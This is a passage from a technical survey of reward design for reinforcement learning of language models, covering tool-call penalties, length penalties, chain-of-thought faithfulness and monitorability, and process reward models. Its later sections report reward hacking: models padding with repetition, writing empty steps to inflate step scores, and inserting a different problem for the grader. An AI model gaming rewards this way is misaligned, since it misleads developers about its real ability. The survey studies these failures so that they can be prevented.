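*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) tests a penalty on tool calls. A correct answer earns 1 minus 0.05 for each call, up to 16 calls, and a wrong answer earns −1. A correct answer with 16 calls still earns 0.2, so any correct answer scores higher than any wrong one. If two calls give the model an 80% chance of success, a third call increases the expected reward only if it raises that chance by more than about 2.2 percentage points.

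In a model with seven billion parameters, this reward cut the average number of tool calls by 59.4%, from 6.83 to 2.77, with accuracy comparable to correctness-only training, so many of the calls had evidently contributed little. The reduction is much larger than the 10% that Liu, Wang and colleagues got from decay, but their figure is for retries, which follow a failed answer, whereas a tool call is a step towards an answer that the model may not need.

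*Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that a strong penalty on every tool call early in training can lead a model to avoid tools instead of learning when they help. This resembles the abstention trap because once the model stops calling a tool, training contains no successful calls to reinforce.

A budget can soften the penalty. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) charges only for excess calls:

penalty = α × max(0, n − B)/B

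Here n is the number of calls, and B is a budget based on a reference solution, with some slack. With a budget of four and α at 0.2, six calls incur a penalty of 0.1, and four or fewer incur none. The formula counts individual calls, so three parallel calls use three units of the budget. The main reward in that system is for covering the calls in the reference solution, which on its own would encourage the model to make as many calls as possible to match more of them. *MATCH* (2026) lists OTC-PO, a call-efficiency penalty from 2025, among the other rewards of this kind.

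Setting a budget requires a reference solution, and long tasks may not have a good one. Another option is to discount the reward for success by the number of turns, as Moonshot AI did for *Kimi Researcher*. *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on AppWorld, a simulated set of applications in which an agent completes tasks such as rearranging a user's alarms. Discounting made the episodes shorter, but the agent also solved fewer hard tasks. Training without a discount worked better at all three model sizes.

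Even a mild discount becomes severe over a long task. With γ at 0.95, the first turn of a successful forty-turn attempt gets 14% of the final reward. On the standard AppWorld test, GRPO with a plain outcome reward completed 75.0% of tasks with the largest model. GiGPO, a method that rewards progress but uses a discount of 0.95 by default, completed 57.0%, and Ma and colleagues trace its poor results to that discount. Their own method, which doesn't discount, rewards each turn for the additional acceptance checks it passes. It completed 78.7%.

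An agent also gets better feedback than "try again", since a failed tool call often returns a message about what went wrong. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) directly tests whether training helps an agent use these messages. It compares two models' next actions in the same 191 situations, each just after a faulty tool call. The model trained with multi-turn reinforcement learning corrected the call in 41.4% of cases and the base model in 27.2%. In one case, the trained model removed an argument that the tool didn't support instead of sending it again.

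## Rewards for shorter reasoning

A reward based only on the final answer does not favor shorter correct solutions over longer ones. A correct solution earns 1 whether it takes 500 tokens or 20,000, although the user must wait for and pay for forty times as much text in the second case.

Models rewarded only for correct answers can become wordier. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes two models trained on mathematics with a reward of 1 for each correct answer. Their reasoning grew until it reached the limit of about 16,000 tokens, and training accuracy then fell because many responses exceeded that limit. Standard GRPO can add to the problem because it divides each response's update by the response's length, so each token in a long wrong answer is penalized less than each token in a short wrong answer. Dr. GRPO removes that division but still doesn't reward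 brevity.

### Needless length and useful checking

Early in 2025, some researchers wanted longer reasoning. In *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I*, Ye, Pham and colleagues (2025) added a bonus for writing more intermediate steps, whether or not the answer was right. With their method, RLSP, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 13.3% to 23.3%, a gain of three problems out of 30. Several of their models began to backtrack and check their work. With a reward for correctness alone, only one model did so, and only in mathematics.

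In one of their examples, some of the extra length is useful and some is needless. The question is how likely a three-digit number ending in 0 is to be divisible by 4. A Llama model trained on correctness alone took six steps and answered 2/9 because it had overlooked some of the possible tens digits. The model trained with the length bonus listed all ten possible endings, which gave it the right answer, 1/2, by step 7. It then continued until step 23 and arrived at 1/2 again. A check that finds no error can still be worth making if an error was likely, but a token count doesn't distinguish such a check from repetition.

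Averages also don't show how much of a response's length is unnecessary. Guo, Hong and Jin (2025) found in *Observe-R1* that correct answers were shorter on average than wrong ones at every level of difficulty, and concluded that excessive reasoning can cause errors. But the pattern could equally arise because models keep writing when they are stuck. By contrast, Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) found in *L1* that accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the reasoning length. Their model used words associated with checking and self-correction about twice as often in 4,096-token responses as in 512-token ones.

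### How the rewards score length

Let n be the length of a response in tokens. Moonshot AI's Kimi k1.5, from January 2025, popularised a reward that compares each response with the shortest and longest in its group:

λ = 0.5 − (n − shortest)/(longest − shortest)

A correct answer earns a reward of 1 + βλ, where λ is the length term and β is its weight. A wrong answer earns βλ if λ is negative and 0 otherwise, so it can be penalized for being long but gets no bonus for being short.

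Aggarwal and Welleck instead put a target in the prompt, such as "Think for 2000 tokens", and use one of two rewards:

- L1-Exact: correctness − α × |target − n|
- L1-Max: correctness × (α × (target − n) + 0.5), with the second factor kept between 0 and 1

They set α to 0.0003 for the exact version, so missing the target by 3,333 tokens costs as much as getting the answer wrong.

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, penalise only correct answers, relative to the typical length of the correct answers to the same question:

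correctness × [1 − α × σ((n − mean)/standard deviation)]

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) keeps the penalty between 0 and α. If α is below 1, any correct answer earns more than any wrong one.

The cosine reward in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* gives wrong answers a reason to run longer. With N as the maximum length, the reward moves smoothly from r₀ at length 0 to r_N at the maximum:

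r_N + ½(r₀ − r_N)(1 + cos(πn/N))

As the response gets longer, the reward for a correct answer falls from 2 to 1, and the reward for a wrong answer rises from −10 to 0. A response that reaches the maximum length without finishing gets −10.

A hard length limit is simpler still. ThinkPrune (2025) cuts every training response at a fixed length and scores the remaining text for correctness.

The table shows the scores of the same four rollouts under each reward. The scores are calculated with β = 1 for Kimi's reward, a target or limit of 2,000 tokens for L1 and the hard limit, α = 0.0003 for both versions of L1, α = 0.2 for Arora and Zanette, and a maximum of 4,000 tokens for the cosine reward.

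| Reward | Correct, 1,000 tokens | Correct, 3,000 tokens | Wrong, 1,000 tokens | Wrong, 3,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi k1.5 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 |
| L1-Exact | 0.70 | 0.70 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| L1-Max | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Arora and Zanette | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |
| Cosine | 1.85 | 1.15 | −8.54 | −1.46 |
| Hard limit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

L1-Exact gives the two correct answers the same reward because each misses the target by 1,000 tokens. It therefore encourages padding when the target is longer than the question needs, which is the main reason for L1-Max.

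The cosine reward sets a confidence threshold for stopping, much like the thresholds for abstaining. At 1,000 tokens, giving an answer has a positive expected reward only if the answer is more than 82% likely to be right. At 3,000 tokens, the threshold is 56%. The long wrong answer scores above the mean of the four, −1.75, so an algorithm that compared each rollout with the group's mean would reinforce it.

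The rewards used by Kimi and by Arora and Zanette both rescale length within the group. If a group consisted of just two correct answers, lengths of 1,000 and 1,010 tokens would produce the same pair of rewards as lengths of 1,000 and 3,000. L1's reward uses the actual token count, so a ten-token difference barely changes it.

### What the savings cost

At the end of 2026, training can remove about half of a model's written reasoning with little change in average accuracy, but the average can hide large losses on questions that need long working. *StartLux-Decision* (October 2026) presents models that reason before making a decision, trained with a length penalty that applies only above a soft budget. A budget of 512 tokens roughly halved the length of the reasoning. Across the budgets and rewards tried, accuracy on held-out questions changed by at most 0.6 points. But on DecisionPivot, a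 test of decisions that require more computation, accuracy on pairs of questions fell to 52.9% with the 512-token budget, from 87.2% for a checkpoint from before reinforcement learning.

With a budget of 2,048 tokens, the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose by 2.5 points on questions where it had previously used fewer than 512 tokens, and fell by 5.9 points where it had used between 2,048 and 4,095. A budget of 3,072 tokens reduced that loss to 4.2 points. The developers chose the larger budget for all the models they released.

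Arora and Zanette had found a milder version of this pattern. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B for 100 steps on 3,200 mathematics problems. One resulting model used about 50% fewer tokens on GSM8K's school-level problems with similar accuracy, 30% fewer on MATH with accuracy one point lower, and 16% fewer on the 2024 AIME with slightly higher accuracy. A stronger penalty, α = 0.2, shortened the AIME responses by 36%, from about 14,000 tokens to 9,000, and lowered accuracy by two points, which is six of the 300 answers from ten attempts at each of 30 problems.

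Only part of the saving came from the length term. Training with α = 0 also shortened the responses, perhaps because these models had been trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 and had never been through reinforcement learning themselves. Training with α = 0.2 used 77% fewer tokens than that run on GSM8K, but only 22% fewer on AIME. By that measure, ordinary reinforcement learning accounts for roughly half of the 5,000 tokens saved on AIME.

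L1 started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already had such training. L1-Exact was about one point less accurate than the same model trained with a 4,000-token limit and no target, mostly because of lower scores on AIME. L1-Max matched that model, often using as few as half as many tokens as L1-Exact. Output lengths were within about 3% of their targets on average in mathematics, but were off by 20–40% in other subjects.

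L1 was also a better short reasoner than the ordinary model from which its family descends:

| Model | Average tokens | MATH | AIME | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 752 | 73.4% | 7.7% | 41.0% |
| L1-Exact | 758 | 70.6% | 9.2% | 41.2% |
| L1-Max | 720 | 78.3% | 11.9% | 46.2% |

The difference between the two models' results reflects all the training that separates them, including DeepSeek's distillation and an earlier round of reinforcement learning, as well as L1. Still, the comparison shows that a model can learn long reasoning and also answer well in a few hundred tokens. Developers have also used L1 in larger systems. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes about 300 training steps with L1-Exact and 100 with L1-Max, at budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

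The cosine reward was meant more to stabilize training than to save tokens. On a Llama-3.1-8B model first fine-tuned on another model's long reasoning, it stopped the runaway growth in length, made training accuracy more stable and improved test results compared with the plain correctness reward.

Cutting a model off at a token limit is much worse than training it to be brief. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (September 2026) tested six models with limits on their output. All six scored zero on AIME with about 1,000 tokens, and three still did with about 4,000. On MATH-500, the best score at 1,000 tokens was 48.6%, from Step-Flash, which was the least accurate of the six without a limit but wrote shorter solutions to easy problems.

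### Why a correct answer can still be too expensive

Arora and Zanette prove that their reward preserves accuracy, but the proof assumes a model that can learn to answer every question correctly. A real model often has to choose between a quick method and a slower, more reliable one. In the example above, a correct answer receives a reward of 0.95 at 1,000 tokens and 0.85 at 3,000. The slower method therefore has a higher expected reward only if it raises the chance of success by more than about 12% in relative terms. If the quick method is right 80% of the time and the slower one, which checks the answer, is right 85% of the time, checking lowers the expected reward and the model learns to skip it.

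With a hard limit, by contrast, the model learns nothing from a question that can't be solved within the limit, because every rollout scores zero. A correct solution cut off one step before the end also gets no credit.

### Budgets that depend on difficulty

One remedy is to penalize length less on hard questions. Most of the new rewards in 2026 do this, using the group's success rate to measure difficulty.

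*Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) applies a penalty only when a response comes within a set distance of the maximum length. For correct answers, it multiplies the penalty by s^γ, where s is the share of rollouts that solved the question. If γ is 1 and one rollout in eight succeeds, that rollout receives an eighth of the usual penalty. It penalizes wrong answers at a fixed rate and always applies the full penalty to responses that hit the maximum, since the model could otherwise use up the whole budget without answering. *PACE* (2026) also ties the strength of the penalty to the success rate, and measures length on a scale from the shortest to the longest response in the group.

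Under GRPO, this weighting matters less than it seems to. When one rollout in eight is correct and wrong answers all earn 0, normalisation gives the correct rollout the same advantage with or without a length penalty. When all eight are correct, the weight is at its maximum. The weighting therefore mainly affects questions of medium difficulty, or training with algorithms that don't normalise.

A group-relative penalty already adapts to difficulty to some extent, but it can adapt too strongly. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) found that Arora and Zanette's reward, applied to a 1.5-billion-parameter model, shortened answers to easy questions too much and failed to limit long answers to hard ones. In an example from training step 800, the model had left out essential parts of its reasoning, which no longer made sense. Arora and Zanette stopped training after 100 steps,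 so this problem may appear only with longer training.

Other methods set a target length for each level of difficulty. *Balancing the Reasoning Load* (2026) uses the average length of correct answers to equally difficult questions. It also reports that responses are longest for questions of medium difficulty. The target matters most for the hardest questions, but these supply few correct answers from which to calculate it. DiPO, the method in *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Models via Difficulty-aware Reinforcement Learning* (2026), uses the model's own output length as a sign of difficulty. This requires no labels, but a needlessly long response to an easy question will make the question look hard.

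According to *APR* (2026), A-DLP sets the length penalty from the gap between the model's accuracy and a reference model's. Unlike a success rate within a group, this gap directly reflects the loss of accuracy that developers worry about. *APR* objects to all penalties on total length, even those that adjust well to difficulty, because they don't identify which part of the response is redundant.

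*Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) partly does this. Its method uses an efficient correct answer in the group as a reference and adds a penalty only to longer correct answers. The penalty applies only to tokens beyond the reference's length where the model was uncertain about the next token. If the reference has 1,000 tokens, a 3,000-token answer can lose credit only for its last 2,000. This protects the early reasoning, but a useful check at the end would still count as excess.

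### When every answer is correct

A small length term can dominate training on questions the model has mastered, for the same reason as the bonuses of a few hundredths in the earlier GRPO example. Arora and Zanette calculated that, under their own reward, if all the answers are correct and their rewards are spread evenly between 1 − α and 1, normalisation gives the shortest answer an advantage of √3 (about 1.73), whatever the value of α. When they trained with normalisation, response length collapsed and accuracy fell sharply.

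They fixed this by comparing each reward with the average reward of the other rollouts and, as in Dr. GRPO, not dividing by the group's standard deviation. In a group with two correct answers of 1,000 tokens and two of 3,000, the advantages at α = 0.2 are about ±0.06 instead of ±1.

The training curves support this fix, since the normalised run lost more accuracy than the others. A strong penalty can still reduce accuracy, however. Even without normalisation, accuracy dropped more at α = 0.4 than at smaller values, probably because the responses shortened faster than the model could adapt.

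*Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) also reports that simply combining a length penalty with the correctness reward often lowers performance. It attributes part of the drop to penalties that don't match the question's difficulty.

### Missing reasoning and added repetition

Rewarding shorter correct responses favors answers with no reasoning at all. Guo and colleagues, who trained models to answer questions about images, gave a bonus to the shortest correct response in a group but withheld it from responses below a minimum length. This removes the reward for skipping the reasoning, but a correct response just above the minimum then earns the most, and a model could reach that length with filler.

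Their 3-billion-parameter model scored 64.9% on MathVista, a test of mathematics with images, against 60.0% with ordinary GRPO. They also changed the response format, the order of the questions and the weight of each question, so this gain doesn't show how much the minimum length contributed.

Models can also exploit rewards that favour length, by padding their responses. With enough training on the cosine reward, the Llama model in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* began to lengthen its responses to hard questions by repeating itself. It also used the word "alternatively" less often, a rough sign that it was trying fewer approaches. The cosine reward penalises long wrong answers less than short ones, so repetition earned the model a higher reward whenever it couldn't find a solution.

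The remedy was a penalty of 0.05 on each token in any 40-token sequence that had already appeared in the response. Repeating a 200-token passage lowers the reward by 10 points before discounting, which is the most a wrong answer could gain by being longer. The penalty shortened the reasoning and improved test scores. It worked better when discounting limited its effect mostly to nearby tokens. MATH-500 accuracy was 58.0% with a discount factor of 0.999 per token and 55.7% with no discounting.

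Discounting the correctness reward as well hurt performance. With a factor of 0.99 per token, a token written 1,000 tokens before the end gets less than a hundredth of a percent of the final reward. The model abandoned approaches too quickly, and its MATH-500 accuracy fell from 50.4% before reinforcement learning to 47.9% after it. Discounting by turn in a long task causes a milder form of the same problem.

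### Does shorter reasoning still explain the answer?

People who supervise models often read the written reasoning to learn why a model gave its answer, and a length penalty could remove the part they need. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested this in October with ThinkPrune's hard limit, L1 and Kimi's group-relative reward, in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*. They trained three models on 2,223 competition problems and then examined the models' reasoning on other tasks.

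Their measure of faithfulness is how much the reasoning helps another model to predict the first model's answer to a similar question. For example, the predictor reads the reasoning about one patient and guesses the diagnosis for a patient with a slightly different record. If its accuracy is a₀ without the reasoning and a₁ with it, the score is

(a₁ − a₀)/(1 − a₀)

A predictor that improves from 70% to 80% therefore gives a score of 33%. The score fell significantly in 11 of 15 combinations of model and length setting, but the size of the cut was a poor guide to the damage:

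| Model and reward | Reduction in length | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, group-relative | 65% | 29.8% | 33.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, group-relative | 75% | 32.7% | 23.0% |
| Olmo3-7B, L1 | about 70% | 38.4% | about 21% |

The hard limit shortened reasoning by 42% on Qwen3-8B and 29% on Olmo3-7B without lowering the score.

Most of the losses came from less consistent answers. If a model answers the same question differently each time, no explanation can make it fully predictable. Across the 15 combinations, changes in faithfulness correlated at 0.87 with changes in consistency and only 0.46 with changes in length. On a diabetes task, the original Olmo model based its answers almost entirely on glucose and wrote that it did. After training with L1, it still named glucose as the main risk, but its answers no longer followed glucose reliably, and the score fell from 76.7%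 to 11.8%.

These comparisons are with the original models, so they don't show how much of the inconsistency comes from rewarding shorter reasoning and how much from further training on mathematics. Separating the two would require a run on the same problems that rewards only correctness.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues also tested whether a monitor reading only the reasoning could detect an outside influence on the answer. For example, they told the model which view the user held, or added to a medical question that most colleagues favoured a particular wrong option. The model mostly still acknowledged such influences in its shortened reasoning, perhaps because this takes only a sentence. Detection got worse when the reasoning was shortened drastically, and the loss depended on its length relative to the original model's reasoning rather than on its absolute length.

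## Credit for sound steps as well as the final answer

Written reasoning can faithfully show how a model reached its answer and still be wrong. A correctness-only reward gives every token in a response the same credit, so training reinforces invalid steps in a response that reaches the right answer and discourages any sound steps in one that doesn't. For example, cancelling the sixes in 16/64 leaves the correct answer, 1/4, so it gets the same reward as a proper simplification.

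If a good solution contains one late mistake, training makes all of it less likely, including the sound steps. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model finding the limit of (eˣ − cos x − x)/x² as x approaches 0. Its first four steps are right, but in the fifth it adds the x² terms incorrectly. It therefore answers 3/2 instead of 1, and GRPO penalises all seven steps equally.

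### When invalid reasoning gets the right answer

Lucky answers are most common when a question has few possible answers. Suppose a model answers a yes/no question in ten rollouts. Four use sound reasoning and are all correct. The other six use invalid reasoning, and half of them are correct by luck. GRPO gives each of the seven correct rollouts an advantage of +0.65 and each of the three wrong ones −1.53. The six invalid rollouts average −0.44, so the update still favours sound reasoning overall, but it reinforces the three lucky rollouts as much as the sound ones.

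For a multiple-choice question with n options, Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, write the chance that invalid reasoning picks the right option as

(1 − λ)s + λ/n

where λ is the weight of random guessing and s is the model's preference for the right option when it isn't guessing. Adding options reduces only the second term. Implausible wrong options raise s, because a model can eliminate them without understanding the question.

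To test this, they trained models on two-option questions and evaluated them on ten-option questions. Qwen2-7B scored 47.0% when the wrong option in training was the one it was most likely to pick, and 39.9% when it was the one it was least likely to pick. A randomly chosen wrong option gave 46.7%, so most of the gain came from avoiding the least likely options.

A model can also reach the correct answer by luck when that answer is hard to guess. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identifies six kinds of lucky solution in a 4-billion-parameter model rewarded only for correct final answers. The 16/64 example belongs to one of them. In others, the model tests a few cases and declares a general rule, or divides by x without checking that x isn't zero. In a "miracle step", the correct result appears after confused working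 that doesn't lead to it.

Memorization may explain many of the miracle steps. When Mang and colleagues made the model answer without any reasoning, the correct answer was among its 64 likeliest candidates for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of those with other kinds of flaws. Larger models also reached correct answers through flawed reasoning. On 32 questions that the small model had only ever solved by luck, this happened in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25.

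### Does correctness-only training favour sound reasoning?

The yes/no example is a case of a theorem by Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. Let p be the share of rollouts with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning ends in a correct answer, β the same chance for unsound reasoning, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. In a large group, the average GRPO advantages are

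- (1 − p)(α − β)/σ for sound reasoning, and
- −p(α − β)/σ for unsound reasoning.

Training therefore makes sound reasoning more likely as long as α is greater than β and the group contains both right and wrong answers. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the first condition can fail when a bias from pretraining happens to produce correct answers.

The theorem also treats all unsound reasoning as a single class. In the yes/no example, a rare shortcut that is right 80% of the time would have an average advantage of +0.22, because the model's overall accuracy is only 70%. Training would reinforce that shortcut even while making unsound reasoning less likely on average. An answer recalled from memory may always be right, and then the reward does not favor deriving it instead.

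Wen and colleagues measure this effect with CoT-Pass@k, a version of pass@k that counts a response as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by DAPO, using an 8-billion-parameter model to judge each piece of reasoning several times. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k as k grew, but on CoT-Pass@k the trained model stayed clearly ahead at every k up to 1,024 on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. AIME 2025 appeared after the base model's training data ended. The advantage was less apparent on MATH-500 and another competition set, and there was none on Minerva, which contains many physics problems.

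In their own training run, the share of correct answers with sound reasoning rose from the first training steps. But after 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, and a substantial fraction of those answers still contained flawed reasoning. This fits the formula, since a group of answers that are all correct produces no update, even if the reasoning is bad.

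These results bear on the dispute over pass@k, but they depend heavily on the judge. Wen and colleagues require reasoning to be complete as well as accurate, so a terse but valid solution from the base model could fail. They checked some of the hardest cases by hand. Yue and colleagues, who also checked solutions by hand, had found sound base-model solutions to most of the hard questions they examined.

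Another objection is that a model may not use its written reasoning at all. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured two properties:

- Causal importance is how much the probability of the final answer changes when they cut the reasoning short and make the model answer.
- Sufficiency is whether a second model, reading only the reasoning, gives the same answer as when it also sees the question.

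They trained Qwen2.5-3B with a correctness reward on 40 tasks, many of them puzzles. Causal importance fell in 19 tasks and sufficiency in 17. A model trained to answer directly was about five points more accurate on average than the one trained to reason in tasks where both measures ended up low. The reasoning model was 18 points more accurate where either measure was high. This is compatible with Wen and colleagues' results on competition mathematics, where a model can seldom reach the answer without working through the steps.

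Yu and colleagues raised both properties by adding either score to the correctness reward, without reducing accuracy. A model could earn the sufficiency score by copying the question into its reasoning, so they also tested a version that removes paraphrases of the question. The gain remained in that version.

Another objection comes from *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (November 2026), which concludes that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) improves behaviour by changing the final output probabilities, while the model's internal representations of arithmetic reasoning errors stay much the same.

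### Scoring each step

A process reward model scores the steps of a solution instead of only its answer. In the simplest version, it estimates the probability that each step is correct. Lightman and colleagues trained one on human labels in 2023 and showed it could be highly effective for mathematics, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Other groups then replaced the human labels with automatic ones by sampling several completions from each step and recording how many succeeded.

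A step can also earn the change it makes in the chance of eventual success. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, define this as

progress = Q(after the step) − Q(before the step)

where Q is the chance that a separate model, the prover, reaches the correct answer from that point. A step that raises the chance from 25% to 60% earns 0.35, one that merely restates the question earns about 0, and a mistake earns a negative amount. They add a multiple of this to the correctness reward.

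The prover has to differ from the model in training, because measuring progress with that same model would add nothing to the ordinary update. It also can't be too weak or too strong. Suppose a good step raises the model's chance of success from 5% to 20%. If the prover is the same model with four attempts, its chance rises from 19% to 59%, so the step's value is easier to see. With 100 attempts, its chance rises only from 99.4% to nearly 100%, so good and bad steps are hard to tell apart.

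In experiments with Gemma models of two and nine billion parameters, rewarding progress raised accuracy on MATH by more than seven points compared with rewarding outcomes alone, and it needed only about a sixth of the samples to match the accuracy of outcome rewards. The smaller model was the best prover for both models.

### Rewarding the steps before the first error

A step score of 0.7 is hard to interpret, but the first mistake in a solution has a definite position. Liu and colleagues therefore use a process reward model only to find that position, in a method they call Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization (VPPO).

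Wrong rollouts often contain a substantial run of correct steps before the first mistake, called the good prefix. Of 3,000 wrong rollouts, 88% began with at least one correct step, and the good prefix made up 34% of the steps on average. For eight of 30 AIME 2025 questions, all 32 full attempts failed, but at least one continuation from a good prefix succeeded. This comparison favors the prefixes because each failed attempt could supply a prefix and each prefix got 32 continuations, for a total of up to 1,024 tries per question.

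The model writes its solution as numbered steps. When the final answer is wrong, a 7-billion-parameter process reward model scores each step, and the method treats the first step scoring below 0.8 as the first error. On 1,700 wrong solutions with known errors, the method picked the correct step 63.2% of the time, an earlier step 25.0% of the time, and a later step 7.3% of the time. It found no error in the other 4.5%. Only picking a later step rewards a mistake, because picking an earlier one shortens the credited prefix and a response with no detected error gets no reward.

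Each token then gets one of three values:

- 1 in a correct response
- 0.5 in the rewarded prefix of a wrong response
- 0 in the rest of a wrong response

The method averages these values over each response, subtracts the mean of those averages across the group, and leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. These are the advantages in a group of eight if the rewarded prefix makes up 40% of every wrong response:

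| Correct rollouts | Correct response | Rewarded prefix | Rest of wrong response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | +0.30 | −0.20 |
| 2 | +0.60 | +0.10 | −0.40 |
| 5 | +0.30 | −0.20 | −0.70 |

Unlike GRPO, VPPO can learn from a group in which every answer is wrong. When most rollouts are correct, however, even the good prefix has a negative advantage. For the instruction-tuned model Qwen3-4B, Liu and colleagues raised these negative advantages to zero, so that the penalty applied only after the rewarded prefix. For the two base models, leaving them negative worked better.

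The following are average accuracies on eight mathematics benchmarks, with 16 answers per question:

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 16.8% | 37.1% |
| GRPO | 33.7% | 36.6% | 42.9% |
| GRPO without the division | 34.0% | 37.0% | 43.3% |
| Correctness plus average step score | 31.8% | 35.2% | 39.8% |
| VPPO | 35.4% | 38.0% | 44.8% |

Adding the average step score made all three models perform worse than they did with GRPO, so the gain comes from how VPPO uses the process reward model. VPPO beat GRPO without the division, the fairest comparison, by 1.0 to 1.5 points. On the 8-billion-parameter model, most of the 1.4-point gain over ordinary GRPO came from one competition, HMMT 2025, where accuracy rose from 5.4% to 12.9%. The average gain on the other seven benchmarks was half a point.

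VPPO also did well when the model had many attempts. The next table covers the 60 questions of AIME 2024 and 2025, and includes a method that trains directly for pass@k:

| Model and measure | None | GRPO | Pass@k training | VPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base, pass@1 | 6.5% | 15.4% | 12.2% | 17.4% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, pass@128 | 47.0% | 49.9% | 54.6% | 53.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, pass@1 | 4.4% | 19.1% | 18.8% | 20.5% |
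| Qwen3-8B-Base, pass@128 | 48.6% | 53.3% | 56.7% | 59.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, pass@1 | 18.6% | 28.1% | 25.4% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, pass@128 | 64.1% | 68.1% | 68.8% | 70.6% |

VPPO's gains over GRPO at 128 attempts amount to one to four questions. On Qwen3-4B, VPPO was slightly behind GRPO at 8 and 16 attempts. The gains probably arise because VPPO rewards the sound opening steps of an unusual method even when the model makes a mistake later. But the prefix reward has to stay well below the reward for a correct answer. On Qwen3-4B-Base, values from 0.3 to 0.7 gave nearly the same accuracy, but 0.9 reduced it to 33.0%, below GRPO's.

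### How models exploit step scores

The first version of VPPO rewarded the whole good prefix, and the model learned to write more, smaller steps. If a long step contains an error near its end, splitting it moves the sound part into the prefix, where it earns credit. In one example, the model took 26 steps on a problem that another version solved in four. Liu and colleagues responded by not rewarding the last part of the prefix, which was usually as many tokens long as the prompt. The number of steps stayed stable, and average accuracy on Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 34.4% to 35.4%.

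Adding up step scores causes a worse problem, because every extra step with a positive score raises the total. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) found that training on summed step scores made a 1.5-billion-parameter model less accurate than training on correctness alone. When asked for the tenth term of a sequence, the model reached a total score of 146.42 by writing empty steps such as "Establish formula" and "Solve", which scored over 0.9, followed by stray words and an emoji.

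How much padding pays depends on how the reward combines the scores. Take a solution with step scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, and add six trivially true steps that score 0.95 each:

| Rule | Original solution | With six trivial steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.9 | 8.6 |
| Average | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Sum after clipping at 0.8 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Minimum | 0.2 | 0.2 |

One of Gao and colleagues' two remedies, clipping, replaces each score r with min(r − η, 0), so steps that score below the threshold η are penalised and all others get zero reward. The other remedy rewards the difference between neighbouring scores, which keeps the total bounded because the differences largely cancel. Progress rewards also keep the total bounded if the estimates of success are accurate. Setlur and colleagues found that rewarding the prover's chance of success, instead of the change in it, produced models that only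 rephrased the question. A strong prover could still solve the problem after each rephrasing, so each one received nearly the full reward.

*Stop Summation* (2025) scores a solution by its worst step instead of summing the scores of all its steps. With summed scores, its models produced steps that resembled thinking but did not solve the problem. Other parts of the algorithm can still create a loophole when the minimum is used. One choice of baseline penalised responses with more steps, and the model learned to put everything into a single step.

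*ScalePRM* (2025) reports that models exploited step rewards by changing how many steps they wrote. They split simple operations into many correct steps when the reward included the average step score, and put the whole solution into one step when the reward divided the credit by the number of steps. Some also added a different problem to the response, which the reward model then graded instead of the original. These responses got perfect scores while test accuracy fell nearly to zero.

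Keeping the final answer in the reward limits the damage but doesn't always prevent it. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained a video-editing agent on both process and outcome rewards. After 30 updates, the process reward was still rising while the outcome reward fell, because the agent kept gathering evidence and often stopped before producing a final result. Reducing the weight of the process reward to zero between updates 20 and 30 prevented this. The agent then scored 0.568 on average, barely above the 0.559 from outcome rewards alone.

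Another safeguard gives any exact answer full reward, regardless of its step scores. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) does this on a problem whose answer is 117. A response of 118, which misses only a final overlap, earns 0.6, and other wrong answers earn credit for their steps. The reward also subtracts 0.3 for repeating steps without reaching the answer, because models learn to repeat early steps that earn credit. But giving any exact answer full reward brings back the problem of rewarding lucky solutions.

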